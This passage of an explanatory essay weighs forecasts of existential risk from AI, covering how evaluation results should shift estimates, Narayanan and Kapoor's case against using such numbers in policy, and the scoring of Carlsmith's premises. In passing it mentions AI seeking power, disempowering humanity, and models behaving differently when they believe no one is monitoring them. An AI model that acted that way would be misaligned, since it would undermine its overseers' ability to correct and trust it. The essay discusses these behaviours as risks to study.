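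The rules of probability limit how far anyone can expect the answer to a single question to move their estimate. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would have after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a concerned participant whose estimate is 20% thinks there is a 40% chance that evaluators will find dangerous abilities. If a positive finding would raise the estimate to 26%, a negative one has to lower it to 16%, since 0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16% = 20%. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% might give a positive finding a 5% chance, and move to 1% if it happened and to about 0.07% if it didn't.

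If the evaluators find these abilities, the sceptic's estimate grows more than eightfold. The gap between the two people's estimates widens from about 20 percentage points to 25, but the ratio between them falls from 167 to 26. If the evaluators don't find them, the gap shrinks to about 16 points and the ratio rises to more than 200. In either case, both people have updated reasonably on the same evidence.

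The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants mostly chose questions about alignment research, while the sceptics chose questions about lethal technology and about AI harmfully seeking power in the real world. The sceptics tended to distrust many-step theoretical arguments as a way to predict the future, so filling in one more stage of Carlsmith's argument might not persuade them of much, but a demonstration could. Faster progress in ordinary AI abilities, which has dominated the news in 2026, did not look like a strong crux for either side.

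### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on such estimates. They argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past cases or by deriving it from a well-tested theory. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases, and nobody has a well-tested theory of it. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as little more than a feeling expressed as a number.

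Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record doesn't solve the problem, because skill at predicting fairly common events over a few years may not carry over to a unique one. The usual scores are also bad at catching exaggerated small risks. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that never happens is penalized only 0.0001 on the Brier score, so a thousand such mistakes add up to no more than the penalty for one forecast of 68% for something that does happen. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

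People who are worried about AI accept much of this. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for a period of months. But Cotra concludes that companies and outside investigators should produce and publish far more evidence, so that scientists can form their own views and eventually agree on standards.

One reply is that a government that lets companies train ever more capable models is already acting as though the risk is small enough, whether or not it writes down an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that and still argue that expressing a rough judgement as a precise number doesn't make it better evidence.

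In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues make a more practical case for quantifying risk. They studied five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. They suggest a single system in which AI developers model the paths from a hazard to a harm, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They also insist that the models account for dependence between events, which public attempts at AI risk estimates tend to neglect.

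The comparison is too favourable to AI, which has no long record of failures to count, as Touzet and colleagues acknowledge. Unreliable numbers can still be useful, depending on where the limit is set. If a regulator won't tolerate more than a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe this century, the medians of the sceptics and the concerned group are both too high, and the regulator doesn't have to decide which group is right. If the limit is 1%, the regulator does have to decide, and can't do so by arithmetic.

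Narayanan and Kapoor would say that 0.12% is no more trustworthy than 20%, and that the right number could be one in a million. This is their strongest point, because the reply above assumes that the sceptics' figure is a lower bound, and that figure is only the opinion of eleven people. However, many of those sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, and a policy that assumes one in a million also relies on an uncertain number.

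Forecasters' accuracy on the early stages of the chain may tell us little about whose total estimate to trust, even though some of those stages, such as whether AI of a certain kind has arrived, will have answers before it is too late. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Kokotajlo and Thorstad, put the first premise, on timelines, at 77% and 75%, but their totals differ by a factor of about two million. Scoring them on that premise gives almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

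If the first premise, about arrival, turns out to be true, the nine reviewers who gave complete answers have a mean remaining product of 16% with equal weights. Weighting them by the probability they gave that premise raises the mean to 18%. The reviewers disagreed more about the second premise, with Kokotajlo giving strong incentives 90% and Thorstad 20%. If that premise also turns out to be true, the mean is 20% with equal weights and 28% with the reviewers weighted by both forecasts.

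The 28% rests on the assumption that each reviewer's six numbers are right or wrong together. But someone can easily be right about what companies want to build and wrong about whether people could stop it. Anyone who thinks a reviewer's accuracy on the early stages is no evidence of their accuracy on the later ones should stay at 20%, and most people will want an estimate between the two. Exact dates would help more than Carlsmith's single deadline of 2070. Kokotajlo's median for APS systems was 2030, and a forecaster who expected them around 2060 could have given the same 77% while being much more surprised by 2026.

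On Carlsmith's numbers, the first two premises account for only 22% of the distance between certainty and his total, measured in logarithms as before, and the other 78% comes from alignment difficulty, high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe. Researchers can test parts of alignment difficulty now, for example by checking whether models behave differently when cues suggest they are not being monitored. Nobody can score a forecast of permanent disempowerment while there is still time to use the result, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully to that stage. It applies much less to arrival, where forecasters can check their public predictions against events and learn from their errors.
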